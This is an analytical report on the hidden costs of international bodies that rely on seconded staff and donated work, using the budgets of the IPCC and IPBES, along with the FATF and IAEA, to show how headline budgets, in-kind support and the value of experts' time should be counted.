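# Counting the full cost of international bodies that rely on seconded staff and national in-kind work

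## What a published budget includes and leaves out

Some international bodies publish small budgets because governments, universities and national agencies do much of their work without charging for it. The best-known case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. It spent CHF 6.9 million (about $8 million) from its trust fund in 2025, according to preliminary figures in a fundraising paper for its members (IPCC, 2026). The IPCC does not pay the scientists who write its reports. Its last full assessment had about 737 lead authors, according to the IPCC's *Audit of 2024 financial statements of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2025), and authors, contributors and reviewers together number in the thousands.

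Most of the trust fund pays for people from developing countries to attend meetings. Much of the rest pays for a small secretariat in Geneva. The authors' salaries are paid by their employers, so they don't appear in the budget.

A headline budget is the yearly total that a body publishes as its own income or spending. It covers what passes through the body's own accounts, which is usually less than the full cost of producing the body's work. The difference matters when people use one body's budget to estimate what another would cost, as often happens in proposals for an international AI agency.

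### Four bodies and their budgets

The four main cases here are three network bodies and one that is largely an inspectorate. Each network body has a small central secretariat, while people and agencies on other payrolls do the main work. An inspectorate employs its own inspectors to check facts on site.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its three working groups assess the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways of limiting it. A task force writes the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions. In December 2026, member governments agreed a 2027 budget of about CHF 10 million ($11.7 million), according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*.

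The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. It was founded in 2012 and has its secretariat in Bonn. It had 153 member states in early 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the IPBES Plenary and Stakeholder Day* (2026). Its budget is roughly $10 million a year. After the United States announced that it would withdraw, the IPBES chair asked members at the February 2026 session for another $2.5 million a year to close a funding gap.

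The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and checks whether countries meet them. Its secretariat is based at the OECD in Paris. Officials lent by member governments do most of the checking, in reviews called mutual evaluations. The FATF's own budget is roughly €10 million a year.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Department of Safeguards employs the inspectors who carry out this verification. The agency's regular budget, which excludes voluntary contributions, is more than €400 million a year, about forty times that of the FATF or IPBES.

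### One body, several headline figures

Even excluding unpaid work, "the IPCC's budget" can mean several different sums. The table draws on the audited accounts, the fundraising paper, the agency report of the December 2026 agreement and a budget paper the IPCC (2025) presented to its members in October 2025.

| Year | Budget (CHF million) | Spending (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.3 at first, 8.4 after revision | 5.5 against the budget, 6.9 in the audited accounts |
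| 2025 | 10.4 | 6.9 (preliminary) |
| 2026 | 12.1 (proposal) | 8.8 (expected) |
| 2027 | 12.5 (forecast in 2025), about 10 (agreed in 2026) | 9.8 (expected in March 2026) |

The IPCC's first budget for 2024 was almost twice what it spent against that budget. The Panel cut the budget only in February 2025, after the year had ended. The audited accounts and the budget comparison give different spending figures for 2024 because the accounts include items that the comparison omits, among them CHF 766,000 of in-kind contributions (staff, premises or services given in place of money) and the growing cost of staff health cover after retirement. The spending in the 2024 accounts and the trust fund's spending in 2025 both come to 6.9 million by coincidence. The 2025 figure is trust fund money, and it matches the fall in the fund's cash.

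Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, from April 2026, gives another figure for the panel's annual operating budget, about $9 million. None of these numbers is wrong, but comparing one body's approved budget with another's actual spending can put the result off by a factor of nearly two for that reason alone. Actual spending is the safer basis for comparison.

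Actual spending is also a limited measure of cost, because it depends on how much money is available. The IPCC received only CHF 3.8 million in 2025, so its cash fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million over the year. The United States had given CHF 1.4 million in 2024, more than a quarter of all contributions, but gave nothing in the first half of 2025. The Pacific news agency PINA reported that an IPCC representative at the 2026 climate meetings in Bonn said only 19 percent of that year's approved budget had arrived. If contributions stay at their 2025 level and spending follows the plan, the IPCC expects the fund to run out of money by the end of 2028.

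Under the harshest of the IPCC's fallback plans, every meeting from 2027 onwards would take place online, and the IPCC would stop translating, editing and printing its new reports. Spending in 2027 would be CHF 3.1 million, compared with CHF 9.8 million under the normal plan, but the scientists would still have the same chapters to write.

In December, governments agreed on the IPCC's 2027 budget after talks in October had ended in stalemate, but they put off the dispute over publication dates to a meeting in March 2027 (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

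### Where the resources come from

Assessed contributions are payments that members owe to an international body, with each member's share set by a formula. The IAEA relies on them for its regular budget, and the FATF's members also pay by formula. The accounts record these contributions in full.

The IPCC and IPBES cannot require their members to pay, so they depend on voluntary contributions. These also appear in the accounts but arrive unevenly. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded that the United Kingdom gave IPBES £1.3 million in 2025 and pledged £500,000 for 2026. The IPBES plenary noted with concern how few members pay anything.

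Voluntary money given to a body on top of its regular budget is called an extrabudgetary contribution, and donors often tie it to a named purpose. It appears in the accounts, but anyone who quotes only the regular budget will miss it. This mistake is especially easy to make with the IAEA, whose resources outside the regular budget come from several sources.

The accounts are patchy on hosting and other in-kind contributions. The October 2025 budget paper lists, in 22 entries, the in-kind contributions that the IPCC received in the first half of that year. Nine are for hosting technical support units, the offices that organise the work of each working group and of the task force. Four governments host the panel's data centre. China, Japan, Spain and WMO provided meeting rooms. WMO also provided office space and administrative services and paid the salary of the IPCC's Secretary, UNEP paid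 the Deputy Secretary, and China lent the secretariat a junior officer. The list has columns for the donor, the activity and the type of help, but none for value, and it leaves out the authors' time.

How the IPCC accounts for a technical support unit's funding depends on the route the money takes. Host governments normally fund the units directly, and the IPCC leaves their costs out of its accounts on the grounds that its secretariat does not control them. Japan instead sends the money for the task force's unit through the IPCC trust fund, and the IPCC treats it as a pass-through, outside its own income. In 2024 this came to CHF 990,930, equal to nearly a fifth of the voluntary contributions that the IPCC counted as revenue that year.

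By contrast, the secretariat added a line of CHF 904,508 for Malaysia's unit to the revised 2025 budget because Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States had earmarked money for it. Offices of the same kind can therefore be missing from the budget, partly included or listed on their own line, regardless of the work they do.

### The accounting rule on services in kind

The accounting rules that the IPCC follows allow it to leave donated services out of its accounts. Like most of the UN system, it uses the International Public Sector Accounting Standards (IPSAS). IPSAS 23, the standard on income for which a body gives nothing of similar value in return, requires a body to record donated goods, such as a lorry, if it can value them reliably. The body may also record donated services, such as a driver's work, but does not have to.

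IPSAS 23 allows the exemption because a body often has little control over people who work for it unpaid and may have no reliable way to put a fair value on their work. It therefore only encourages bodies to disclose what sort of services they received. Its successor, IPSAS 47, came into force on 1 January 2026 and also leaves the choice to each body. The IPCC planned to adopt the new standard a year early.

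Bodies that use the option still have to decide which services to count. The IPCC records those that directly support its approved activities and that it can measure reliably. It enters them as both revenue and expense, so they do not change the year's surplus or deficit. Very little qualifies, and everything recorded in the 2024 accounts, CHF 766,000 in total, could be valued from a payroll or a rental rate. The Secretary's pay was CHF 291,000 and the Deputy Secretary's was CHF 259,000. The other CHF 216,000 was office space, which the IPCC valued by multiplying the floor area by the going rent and adding utilities.

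The notes to the accounts also describe contributions that did not qualify for inclusion. WMO's administrative support is left out because its cost is "not quantifiable". The help that countries give when they host meetings is left out because the IPCC neither controlled it nor could value it reliably, and all of the authors' work is left out for the same reason. Italy's court of audit examined the accounts and concluded that they present the IPCC's finances fairly. Under the accounting standard they do, but they describe the labour that produces the reports only in a paragraph of text, with no figure attached.

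The argument that a budget should leave out work the body does not control is fair. An IPCC author answers to a university or an institute, and the secretariat in Geneva cannot order that author to work on a chapter. The argument that authors' time cannot be measured reliably is weaker outside accounting. An auditor needs a value that would survive a challenge, but someone planning a new institution needs to know whether the missing sum is nearer to one million or fifty million, and a rough estimate of the authors' time is enough for that.

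### A budget line that rose by CHF 300,000

The IPCC's 2026 budget shows how the rule affects a headline figure. The secretariat's main budget line was CHF 2,865,339 for 2025, and the IPCC proposed raising it by CHF 300,000, or just over 10 percent, to CHF 3,165,339 for 2026. A reader who saw only these totals would naturally conclude that the secretariat was growing.

The breakdown of the line rules that out. Staff costs were the same in both years, although CHF 146,400 for temporary staff moved under the heading of established posts. Computing, utilities, training and miscellaneous costs did not change. Only administrative support from WMO grew, from CHF 150,000 to CHF 450,000. According to the budget paper, the trust fund would now pay for part of this support, which WMO had previously provided in kind.

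The IPCC's delivery cost is the value of everything used to produce its outputs, whoever pays for it. It equals the trust fund's spending (*C*) plus the value of everything the IPCC receives without a bill (*U*). If the charge reflects what the support was worth, the change adds 300,000 to *C* and takes 300,000 from *U*, so the delivery cost stays the same. The expense has moved from WMO's own budget to the IPCC's donors. WMO is one of those donors, having paid CHF 125,000 into the trust fund in June 2025.

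When the IPCC signed its 2024 accounts in June 2025, it noted that the cost of this support could not be quantified. By October, part of the support had a price. The two organisations may have calculated the cost in the meantime, or they may have negotiated a round figure. Either way, a cost described as "not quantifiable" in a set of accounts may only be one that nobody has yet needed to put a figure on.

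The size of the new charge is slightly uncertain. The March 2026 fundraising paper puts the trust fund's allocation for WMO support at CHF 300,000 a year, but this could be either the transferred part alone or a smaller total than the secretariat had proposed. The IPCC keeps that allocation in all of its spending plans up to 2029, including the one that eliminates travel.

Costs can also shift from an international body to the countries that host its meetings. In 2024 the IPCC spent CHF 1.07 million on scoping meetings, expert meetings and workshops, less than half of the CHF 2.34 million it had budgeted for them. Fewer people came than planned, and some host countries paid meeting costs that the IPCC had expected to cover. The IPCC classed both as savings, although the second was an expense for the host countries.

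### The work that nobody bills

Rent and administrative support are small items that an accountant could price with some effort. A network body's headline budget usually leaves out three larger resources.

The cost of seconded officials is the easiest to trace. A seconded official works for another organisation for a fixed period, while the home employer usually keeps paying some or all of the salary. China, for example, lent a junior officer to the IPCC secretariat. The home employer's payroll records what it pays, even if the receiving body never gets the figure. That is why the salaries that WMO and UNEP pay for the IPCC's two senior posts reached the accounts.

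Donated expert time is harder to count because payroll records do not separate it from the rest of a professor's work. The body does not pay these experts, who work during hours their employer allows or on evenings and weekends. Inside Climate News reports that researchers each put hundreds of hours into the IPCC's major reports. IPBES also relies on donated time, and the team behind its 2026 assessment of business and biodiversity had to answer more than 6,000 comments from reviewers.

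The last resource is the assessment work that national agencies do at their own expense and whose results an international body uses or requires. The IPCC's task force writes the methods for counting greenhouse gas emissions, and each government does the counting. The FATF's standards require countries to assess their own exposure to money laundering, and states under IAEA safeguards keep their own records of nuclear material. Governments would want some of this information even if the international body did not exist, so how much of the expense is a cost of running the body and how much is a cost of following its rules can be debated.

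## Which costs belong to the body

IPBES's published figures for 2022 can add up to $6.6 million, about $9 million or more than $70 million. The total depends mostly on which costs one counts as belonging to the body, and little on prices, so deciding which costs to count is the first step in any estimate of full cost.

### Three totals

The narrowest total is the headline budget, measured by actual spending (*C*). IPBES's members approved $8.9 million for 2022, and the secretariat spent $6.6 million of it, according to IPBES's *Dispositifs financiers et budgétaires pour la Plateforme* (2023), a budget paper for that year's plenary. The unspent $2.3 million was more than all the in-kind support IPBES listed for 2022, so using the approved budget as the headline figure would have given a higher total than adding that support to actual spending.

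Delivery cost also includes the unbilled resources, *U*, so it equals *C* + *U*. For IPBES, *U* includes authors' hours, lent staff, meeting rooms and the part of a technical support unit that a host institute pays for. These resources go mainly into assessments and the training and policy support around them.

The widest total is *C* + *U* + *K*, where *K* is the compliance cost, meaning what states or firms spend on being assessed and meeting the rules. *K* is close to zero for IPBES, because it assesses published research and nobody has to act on the results. It is also small for the IPCC, unless one counts the greenhouse gas inventories that governments compile with its methods. But for the FATF and the IAEA, *K* may well exceed *C* and *U* combined, because states have to pass laws, keep records and receive assessors or inspectors, and many firms have to comply with the rules too.

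Each total suits a different decision. A government deciding how much to contribute next year needs the headline budget. Someone designing a new body needs the delivery cost, because the body will need staff time and rooms no matter who provides them. A legislature deciding whether a system of rules is worth having needs the total that includes compliance costs, to compare with the benefits.

People often cite one total when they need another. Shortly before IPBES released its "nexus" assessment, on the links among biodiversity, water, food and health, Down To Earth's *IPBES plenary* (2024) put the "total cost" at more than $1.5 million. IPBES's own spending and budget lines for the assessment come to about $1.9 million for 2022 to 2024, so the reported figure must be trust fund money. Spread over 165 experts and three years, $1.5 million is about $3,000 per expert per year, which is less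 than IPBES budgets for one expert's trip to a longer meeting.

Reviewers with full access to the body can run into the same problem. Stott, Tshidada and colleagues (2025), in *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030*, wrote that IPBES works with a fraction of the budget of similar programmes such as the IPCC. But they put IPBES's spending at $7–8 million a year, and the IPCC spent about the same from its trust fund in 2025, roughly $8 million. Their claim might hold for a total that includes spending outside the trust fund, since host governments pay directly for most of the IPCC's technical support units, but they do not specify such a total.

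### What would have happened anyway

Delivery cost, as defined above, includes every resource used. A stricter method excludes any spending that would have happened even if the body did not exist. If *T*₁ is what everyone spends with the body in place and *T*₀ is what they would spend without it, the additional cost is *T*₁ − *T*₀.

A government thinking of closing IPBES should look at the additional cost, because that is what closing it would save. A planner who wants to build a second IPBES should count every resource, because the experts it needs may not already be doing the work.

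For people on salaries, the test is better applied to the work than to the pay, by asking whether someone would have done the work anyway. A university pays its ecologists the same whether or not they write for IPBES, so the additional spending is zero, and the test taken literally would wrongly count no cost. The chapter still takes hours that would have gone into teaching, other research or free time, and the value of the displaced activity is the opportunity cost.

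Some entries in IPBES's records fail even this gentler version of the test, at least in part. IPBES's *Capacity-building activities by supporting organizations and institutions in the period 2022-2023* (2023) lists learning material for a conservation course at Stellenbosch University in South Africa. The university would presumably teach conservation without IPBES, so IPBES adds only the time someone spent building its assessment into the course, and perhaps not all of that.

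The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe *T*₀. Without the FATF, governments might have spent less on fighting money laundering, or they might have set up another body, or the largest financial centres might have imposed their own demands on everyone else. Estimating the additional cost means guessing what would have happened, whereas a count of every resource used can draw on records, even if they are patchy. The full count should therefore come first, with the additional cost beside it as a range.

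### Work with two purposes

A joint cost arises when one piece of work serves both a national and an international purpose. Suppose a country's environment institute could review the state of its wetlands for its own ministry for $100,000, or for an international panel for $80,000 (the numbers are invented). One review that serves both would cost $130,000, because most of the reading and fieldwork overlaps. That saves $50,000, and the institute can divide the $130,000 between the two purposes in several ways.

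| Way of splitting | Charged to the panel ($) | Charged to the country ($) |
|---|---|---|
| The panel bears only what it adds | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| The two share the saving equally | 55,000 | 75,000 |
| In proportion to what each would cost alone | 58,000 | 72,000 |
| Half each | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| The country bears only what it adds | 80,000 | 50,000 |

Any charge to the panel between $30,000 and $80,000 is defensible. Below $30,000, the country would be subsidising the panel, and above $80,000, the panel would do better to commission its own review. With two purposes, the Shapley value from game theory divides the saving equally, so the panel pays its stand-alone cost of $80,000 minus half the $50,000 saving, or $55,000.

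The additional-cost test always produces the bottom of the range. This is harmless for a single body, but if everyone uses the test, the combined total leaves out shared costs. If the panel reports $30,000 and the ministry reports only the $50,000 that its own needs add, the total is $80,000 for work that cost $130,000, so $50,000 is missing. If both report their stand-alone costs, the total is $180,000 because the same $50,000 is counted twice. An estimate for a single body should give both ends of the range, and a sum across bodies needs a split that adds up to actual spending.

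The full cost of each IPBES technical support unit belongs in the delivery cost because the unit works for IPBES. Splitting the bill with a host does not make it a joint cost. According to Stott and colleagues, IPBES's trust fund pays about half of each unit's cost and the host pays the rest. IPBES's *Financial and budgetary arrangements for the Platform* (2023) allows $150,000 a year for a typical unit. That pays for one full-time professional, a part-time assistant and travel, on the assumption that the host will contribute a similar amount.

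The nexus assessment's unit sat inside the secretariat rather than with an outside host, and the trust fund's budget for it in 2023 was $331,900. The unit for another assessment, on the causes of biodiversity loss, had a budget of $120,000, and the University of Montpellier contributed to its costs. Most of the difference probably reflects who pays, since $331,900 is close to twice the typical allowance.

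### Four hard cases

An ecologist who is already planning a review article on pollinators might join an IPBES chapter on the same subject. Reading the literature serves both projects, while attending author meetings, answering reviewers and defending the text before governments serve only IPBES. The additional-cost test therefore excludes the hours spent reading. A planner should count all the hours, because a new panel on a new subject may not find an author who has already done the reading.

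No total should include the cost of the research that a panel summarises. The nexus assessment drew on as many as 6,500 references, according to Down To Earth. Even at a notional $10,000 each, which is far too low for most field studies, they would add $65 million, more than forty times the reported cost of the assessment. Nearly all of those researchers would have done the work anyway, and the same papers would be counted again in the cost of every other review that cites them. Work done because the panel needs it, such as a set of model runs for a particular chapter, is an exception. It belongs in the delivery cost, or in the joint-cost range if the modellers also wanted it for themselves.

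A finance ministry has to supervise banks with or without the FATF, because bank failures are expensive. The cost of ordinary supervision of banks' ability to pay their debts therefore belongs in none of the totals. Checks on money laundering are a joint cost, since most governments have their own reasons to want them, and they count as compliance. Preparing for a FATF evaluation and answering the assessors' questions is also compliance, and nearly all of that cost is additional. But if the ministry lends an official to evaluate another country, that official's time is part of the FATF's delivery cost and counts in *U* rather than *K*.

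A host government's spending on rooms, security and support staff for a meeting counts as a cost of the body, because the test is what would happen if the body did not exist. The United Kingdom hosted the IPBES plenary in Manchester in February 2026 under a treaty with the UN Environment Programme, published as the UK Government's *Agreement between the United Nations as represented by the United Nations Environment* (2026). If the United Kingdom had declined, IPBES would have met elsewhere, but without IPBES there would have been no plenary for more than 1,680 people to register for. Including the travel of the host's own ministers to side events, or a campaign to promote the city, is harder to justify.

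A body may not find a host for every meeting. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that, during the Manchester session, the IPBES chair said the secretariat had received no offer to host the next plenary. If none arrives, the trust fund will probably have to cover more of the cost, and the headline budget will rise even though the meeting costs about the same.

### What IPBES lists, and what it says it catalysed

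IPBES is a good test of these definitions because, unlike the IPCC, it publishes the dollar value of the support it isn't billed for. In 2022 the total was $1,820,800. Technical support units accounted for $1.15 million, and two people who worked in the secretariat but were paid by others accounted for about $330,000. Venues, logistics and participants' costs for meetings and workshops made up $185,000. The remaining $160,000 covered extra activities such as stakeholder networks and local arrangements for the plenary. Where it could, IPBES used the price of the equivalent item in its work programme, and otherwise it used the donors' own figures.

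Few would dispute that all of these items pass the additional-cost test, but the 2022 list is incomplete. It has no entry for the secretariat's premises in Bonn, although Germany gives the secretariat in-kind support. IPBES's *Financial and budgetary arrangements for the Platform* (2021) mentions seven volunteer interns who each worked full time for three to six months in 2019 and 2020, but gives no value for their work.

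Travel is a larger gap. For one nexus author meeting in 2024, IPBES planned on 162 participants and budgeted $3,750 each for the 80 whose travel it would pay for. At the same rate, the other 82 would cost their employers or governments about $307,000. The 2022 list has no entry for travel paid for by employers or governments, so $1.8 million is better read as a minimum.

Another table in the same budget paper gives examples of research and capacity-building that IPBES says it "catalysed" in 2022 and 2023. These total $113.3 million. Calls for proposals and grants from research funders make up $108.6 million, the largest being a $40 million call on biodiversity monitoring by Biodiversa+, a European partnership of funders. The other $4.7 million went on training and helping countries carry out their own ecosystem assessments.

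The table below adds the items one at a time. It includes Germany's extrabudgetary contribution of $982,367 for the 2022 plenary and IPBES's estimate of its experts' unpaid time. It uses half of the catalysed money as the figure for 2022, which is a rough estimate because a research grant can run for years.

| Item | 2022 ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending against the approved budget | 6.6 | 6.6 |
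| German money for the plenary | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Listed in-kind support | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Experts' time | 4.0–8.0 | 13.4–17.4 |
| Catalysed activities (half of two years) | 56.7 | 70.1–74.1 |

Including the last item more than quadruples the delivery cost. Someone who overlooked the two-year period and added the whole $113.3 million would get about $130 million, nearly twenty times what IPBES spent.

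The research money should stay out of delivery cost, which covers what goes into the body's outputs. In most of these calls, funders read IPBES's reports, saw what was missing and paid for studies to fill the gaps. A grant announced in 2022 cannot have helped to produce an assessment that came out in 2019. Some of the results may feed into the second global assessment, due in 2028, but they would then be research that a panel summarises, and the argument about the 6,500 references would apply.

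Funders might also have spent much of the money without IPBES. Biodiversa ran joint calls in 2019 and 2020 as well, and research funders have budgets to spend every year. IPBES may have changed the subject of a call without changing its size. A biodiversity scientist might value that influence highly, but the full $40 million would not be a cost of IPBES.

IPBES's members now treat the figure as a measure of results. In February 2026 they adopted indicators for judging whether the work programme is effective, and one of them is the number of projects or the amount of funds "catalyzed to address the knowledge gaps", as Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. The amount rose from $59.5 million in 2019–2020 to $113.3 million in 2022–2023, while listed in-kind support stayed between $1.6 million and $1.8 million a year. Counting these funds as a cost would make IPBES look about $27 million a year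 more expensive because it had persuaded more people to fund research.

The case for exclusion is weaker for the $4.7 million of capacity-building. Building capacity is one of IPBES's own objectives, and some of these projects do this directly. One $0.1 million project trains people in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia in coordination with IPBES's technical support unit. Others help governments with national assessments they might have wanted anyway. A fair count would include the projects that carry out a task in the work programme and would not otherwise exist. Even if every project qualified, the delivery cost would rise by about $2.4 million a year, which is less than the uncertainty over experts' time.

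### Counting each resource once

Most double counting happens when someone adds up tables that weren't meant to be added. IPBES's table of earmarked cash for 2022 comes to $3.1 million, but $854,000 of that is already in the main table of contributions, according to a footnote. The other $2.3 million is not, because it paid for things outside the approved budget. Adding only the $2.3 million to the main table's total counts all of this income once.

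The total should count what the body used in the year, not what donors gave. Contributions fund spending, so including both counts the same money twice. Contributions can also arrive before the year in which they are used. The $2.3 million includes $1,295,000 from the United States for the 2023 plenary, which arrived a year early and should be counted in 2023.

The trust fund spent $1,517,515 on the 2022 plenary in Bonn, for example. Germany added $982,367 in extrabudgetary money, and the in-kind list has $47,000 from the German environment ministry and $23,000 from the city. Because the German cash covered costs outside the approved budget, these four amounts can be added without double counting, for a total of $2.57 million. Germany also gave $208,768 for participants' travel, but that money went through the trust fund and is already included in the fund's spending. Counting it again would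 raise the total to $2.78 million.

In-kind support should be added to actual spending, not to an approved budget. In 2018 IPBES underspent partly because countries and organisations donated meeting venues it had budgeted for. Adding the donated venues to that year's budget would count them twice, once as budgeted spending and once as a gift. The later detailed budgets avoid this by entering a venue at $0 when a host has promised it.

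Each seconded staff member should be counted only once. In 2022, UNEP seconded a programme officer to the IPBES secretariat, a contribution valued at $143,000. An analyst who added up the cost of everyone working in the secretariat and then added the list of in-kind contributions would count this officer twice. Adding UNEP's own payroll would count the officer a third time. The safest method is to list the people first and then record who pays for each.

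The same method helps when the payer changes. France paid for the secretariat's head of development, who ran its fundraising, until August 2022. The in-kind list values this at $279,800 for 2020 and $186,500 for 2022, which is eight months at the earlier rate. IPBES then set out to fill a post on its own budget, but the post stayed vacant until August 2024. This change looks like lost support in a list of donations and like growth in the budget. A list of people would show one job, paid for first by France and then by IPBES, that was vacant for two years in between.

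Experts' time can also overlap with other items. If a catalysed grant pays a researcher for hours spent writing for IPBES, those hours are counted in both the grant and the estimate of donated time. Such overlaps are hard to trace in older records. A list of capacity-building support from IPBES (2019) gives values "as reported by the organization", but many entries have none. The list also often puts the trust fund and an in-kind donor on the same line without showing what each contributed.

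### Is every boundary arbitrary?

A sceptic can challenge any of these boundaries by asking why an author's hours should count but not the author's years of training, or why the host's conference centre should count but not the airport. No fact about IPBES settles where its costs stop, so people who want it to look cheap or expensive can choose a boundary that suits them. The sceptic might add that a range from $6.6 million to $74 million is too wide to be useful.

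The sceptic is right that there is no uniquely correct total, but the range overstates the problem. Almost all of its width comes from the catalysed research, and there is a strong case for leaving that out. Most of the other disputes are small. Counting the branding of the Bonn plenary, for example, would add at most $70,000, which is what the ministry and the city provided for branding, support staff and logistics together. The large uncertainty remaining in the delivery cost is the value of experts' time, which is more a problem of measurement and pricing than of deciding which costs to include.

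Most of the remaining harm comes from comparing one body's headline budget with another's delivery cost as if both were "the cost". Publishing the totals separately, each with a label and a list of what it includes, removes most of that harm because it makes the mistake easy to spot. A reader who thinks donated venues should not count can also take them out and see what changes.

Even when costs are labelled, some bodies keep more complete records than others. IPBES assigns a monetary value to much of its in-kind support, while the IPCC does so for very little. Comparing their published in-kind support would therefore make IPBES look more dependent on donations simply because its secretariat kept a better list. Each total should be accompanied by a list of the items that nobody has priced, and those items should never be counted as zero.

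## Donated expert time and how to price it

IPBES estimated that its experts donated time worth $4.0 million to $8.0 million in 2022. Its trust fund spent $6.6 million that year, so the donated time may have been worth more than the fund's spending, or much less. To make the estimate, IPBES multiplied the number of experts by an assumed share of the year and an average academic salary. The salary figure affects the result more than the number of hours does.

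### Three ways to price an hour

Payroll cost is what an employer spends on the hours its employee gives away:

payroll cost = *h* × *w* × (1 + *a*)

Here *h* is the number of hours, *w* is the hourly salary, and *a* is an allowance, as a share of salary, for pensions and overheads such as offices and administration.

Replacement cost is what the body would have to pay someone else to do the work:

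replacement cost = *H* × *p*

*H* is the number of hours the hired person would need, which may differ from *h*, and *p* is that person's full hourly price.

Opportunity cost, the value of what the donated hours displace, has two parts because some hours come out of paid work and some out of free time:

opportunity cost = (*h*₁ × *v*₁) + (*h*₂ × *v*₂)

*h*₁ and *v*₁ are the hours taken from work and their hourly value, and *h*₂ and *v*₂ are the same for free time.

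Suppose a scientist earns $60,000 for a year of 1,760 hours, or about $34 an hour, and gives a panel 200 hours (the numbers are invented). With 50 percent added for pensions and overheads, the payroll cost is about $10,200. A consultant who charged $75 an hour and worked at the same speed would cost $15,000. The opportunity cost is about $6,800 if half the hours displaced teaching and research, valued at the full payroll rate, and the other half came from evenings, valued at half the scientist's hourly salary.

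The International Labour Organization's *Manual on the Measurement of Volunteer Work* (2011), written for national statistical offices, recommends valuing volunteer time at replacement cost. This means using the wage for the work done rather than the volunteer's usual wage, so a lawyer who paints a school fence is counted as a painter. The method suits a scientist who works for a panel at weekends. It fits less well when a university treats the panel as part of the scientist's job, because the university is then the donor and its payroll shows what it gave.

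The methods give similar figures when experts do their usual kind of work, in working hours, for a salary close to the market rate. The figures differ when experts do work that needs less skill. For example, volunteer authors proofread the translations of the physical science report in the last assessment, according to a progress report by the IPCC (2022). Replacement cost would price those hours at a proofreader's rate, while opportunity cost would price them at the value of the research the climate scientists gave up. By contrast, the payroll cost of a professor in a country with low salaries may be a small fraction of the replacement cost, which is what an international consultant would charge for the same chapter.

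Replacement cost also covers only the drafting of a report, not governments' acceptance of it, whatever hourly rate is used. The sociologist Adam Standring told Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, that the IPCC's purpose is as much the process as the content, and that its authority depends largely on its international reach. A hired team could write the text, but governments might not accept it as readily as a report by scientists from their own regions.

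Replacement cost is still the best guide for someone planning a new body, who has to find the labour somewhere. Payroll cost suits a ministry that wants to know what its universities and institutes already contribute.

### How IPBES reached its figure

IPBES used the payroll method with no allowance for pensions or overheads:

value = number of experts × share of the year × annual salary

The estimate covers 775 experts in 2022: authors, task force members and the members of IPBES's two governing committees, one administrative and one scientific. It assumes that each gave 10 to 20 percent of a year, equivalent to 78 to 155 people working full time, and values that time at an academic salary of $52,000. The low end is 775 × 0.10 × $52,000, or $4.03 million, and the high end is twice that.

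IPBES also published its yearly head counts back to 2014, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The table adds up the experts for each year in a period and compares the total with the published value.

| Period | Sum of yearly expert counts | Recomputed ($ million) | Published ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 2,715 | 14.1–28.2 | at least 14 |
| 2019–2020 | 1,031 | 5.4–10.7 | 5.4–10.7 |
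| 2014–2020 | 5,586 | 29.0–58.1 | 29.4–57.7 |
| 2022 | 775 | 4.0–8.1 | 4.0–8.0 |
| 2014–2022 | 6,971 | 36.2–72.5 | 36.2–72.4 |

The arithmetic holds up: the 2014–2020 total in IPBES's 2021 budget paper is off by only about 1 percent at each end. In 2017, IPBES told its members that experts had contributed "at least $14 million" in 2014–2016, apparently quoting the low end of the same range. But the calculation assumes that each expert gave 10 percent of a year, and some on the list may have given less.

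IPBES received $52.1 million in cash from 2014 to 2022 and described the value of its experts' donated time as comparable. On its own figures, that time was worth 70 to 140 percent of the cash.

The yearly values vary a lot because the number of experts depends on the timetable of assessments. IPBES had 1,172 experts in 2016, when it was preparing four regional assessments and one on land degradation, and 498 in 2020. The formula gives $6.1–12.2 million for 2016 and $2.6–5.2 million for 2020. Neither year is close to typical, but 2022 is a fair choice because its 775 experts match the nine-year average.

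The same formula can price a single report. IPBES's assessment of the causes of biodiversity loss took 101 experts three years, and Down To Earth reported its "total cost" as more than $1.5 million. At $52,000 a year, the experts' time comes to between $1.6 million and $3.2 million. Even the low estimate is about as much as the reported cost of the whole assessment.

### What happens when the assumptions change

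The $52,000 salary comes from *Paying the Professoriate*, a 2012 book edited by Philip Altbach and others that compares academic pay in 28 countries. IPBES used the same figure in its 2021 and 2023 papers without adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices rose by a little over a quarter between 2012 and 2022, so a salary that kept pace would have reached about $66,000. This is only a rough correction, because academic pay did not keep pace everywhere.

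The currency conversion has the opposite effect. The book gives salaries at purchasing power parity, which reflects what the money buys locally. If prices in a country are 40 percent of the American level, a salary worth $20,000 at market exchange rates becomes $50,000 at purchasing power parity. That is a reasonable way to compare professors' living standards, but a poor basis for comparison with the trust fund, which holds ordinary dollars. Converting every salary at market exchange rates would lower the average by an amount that depends on where the experts work.

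The average may also misstate what IPBES's experts earn. It represents them only if they are spread across countries in roughly the way the average weights those countries, and people whom governments nominate as leading specialists probably earn more than the typical academic in their own country.

The estimate understates the payroll cost because it leaves out pensions and overheads. A university that gives up a fifth of a professor's year also gives up a fifth of what it spends on that professor's pension, office and support. The right allowance for these costs varies by country.

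In 2019 and 2020, IPBES itself valued the time of UNEP's seconded programme officer, who held a post at the UN's mid-career P-4 grade, at $180,600 a year, about three and a half times the academic salary. The table shows the effect of applying this figure and the other changes to the 775 experts of 2022. The market-rate salary of $35,000 and the 50 percent allowance are illustrative assumptions.

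| Price of a year's work | Value of experts' time, 2022 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| $35,000 (lower salary at market exchange rates) | 2.7–5.4 |
| $52,000 (IPBES's figure) | 4.0–8.1 |
| $66,000 (adjusted for US inflation) | 5.1–10.2 |
| $78,000 (IPBES's figure plus 50 percent) | 6.0–12.1 |
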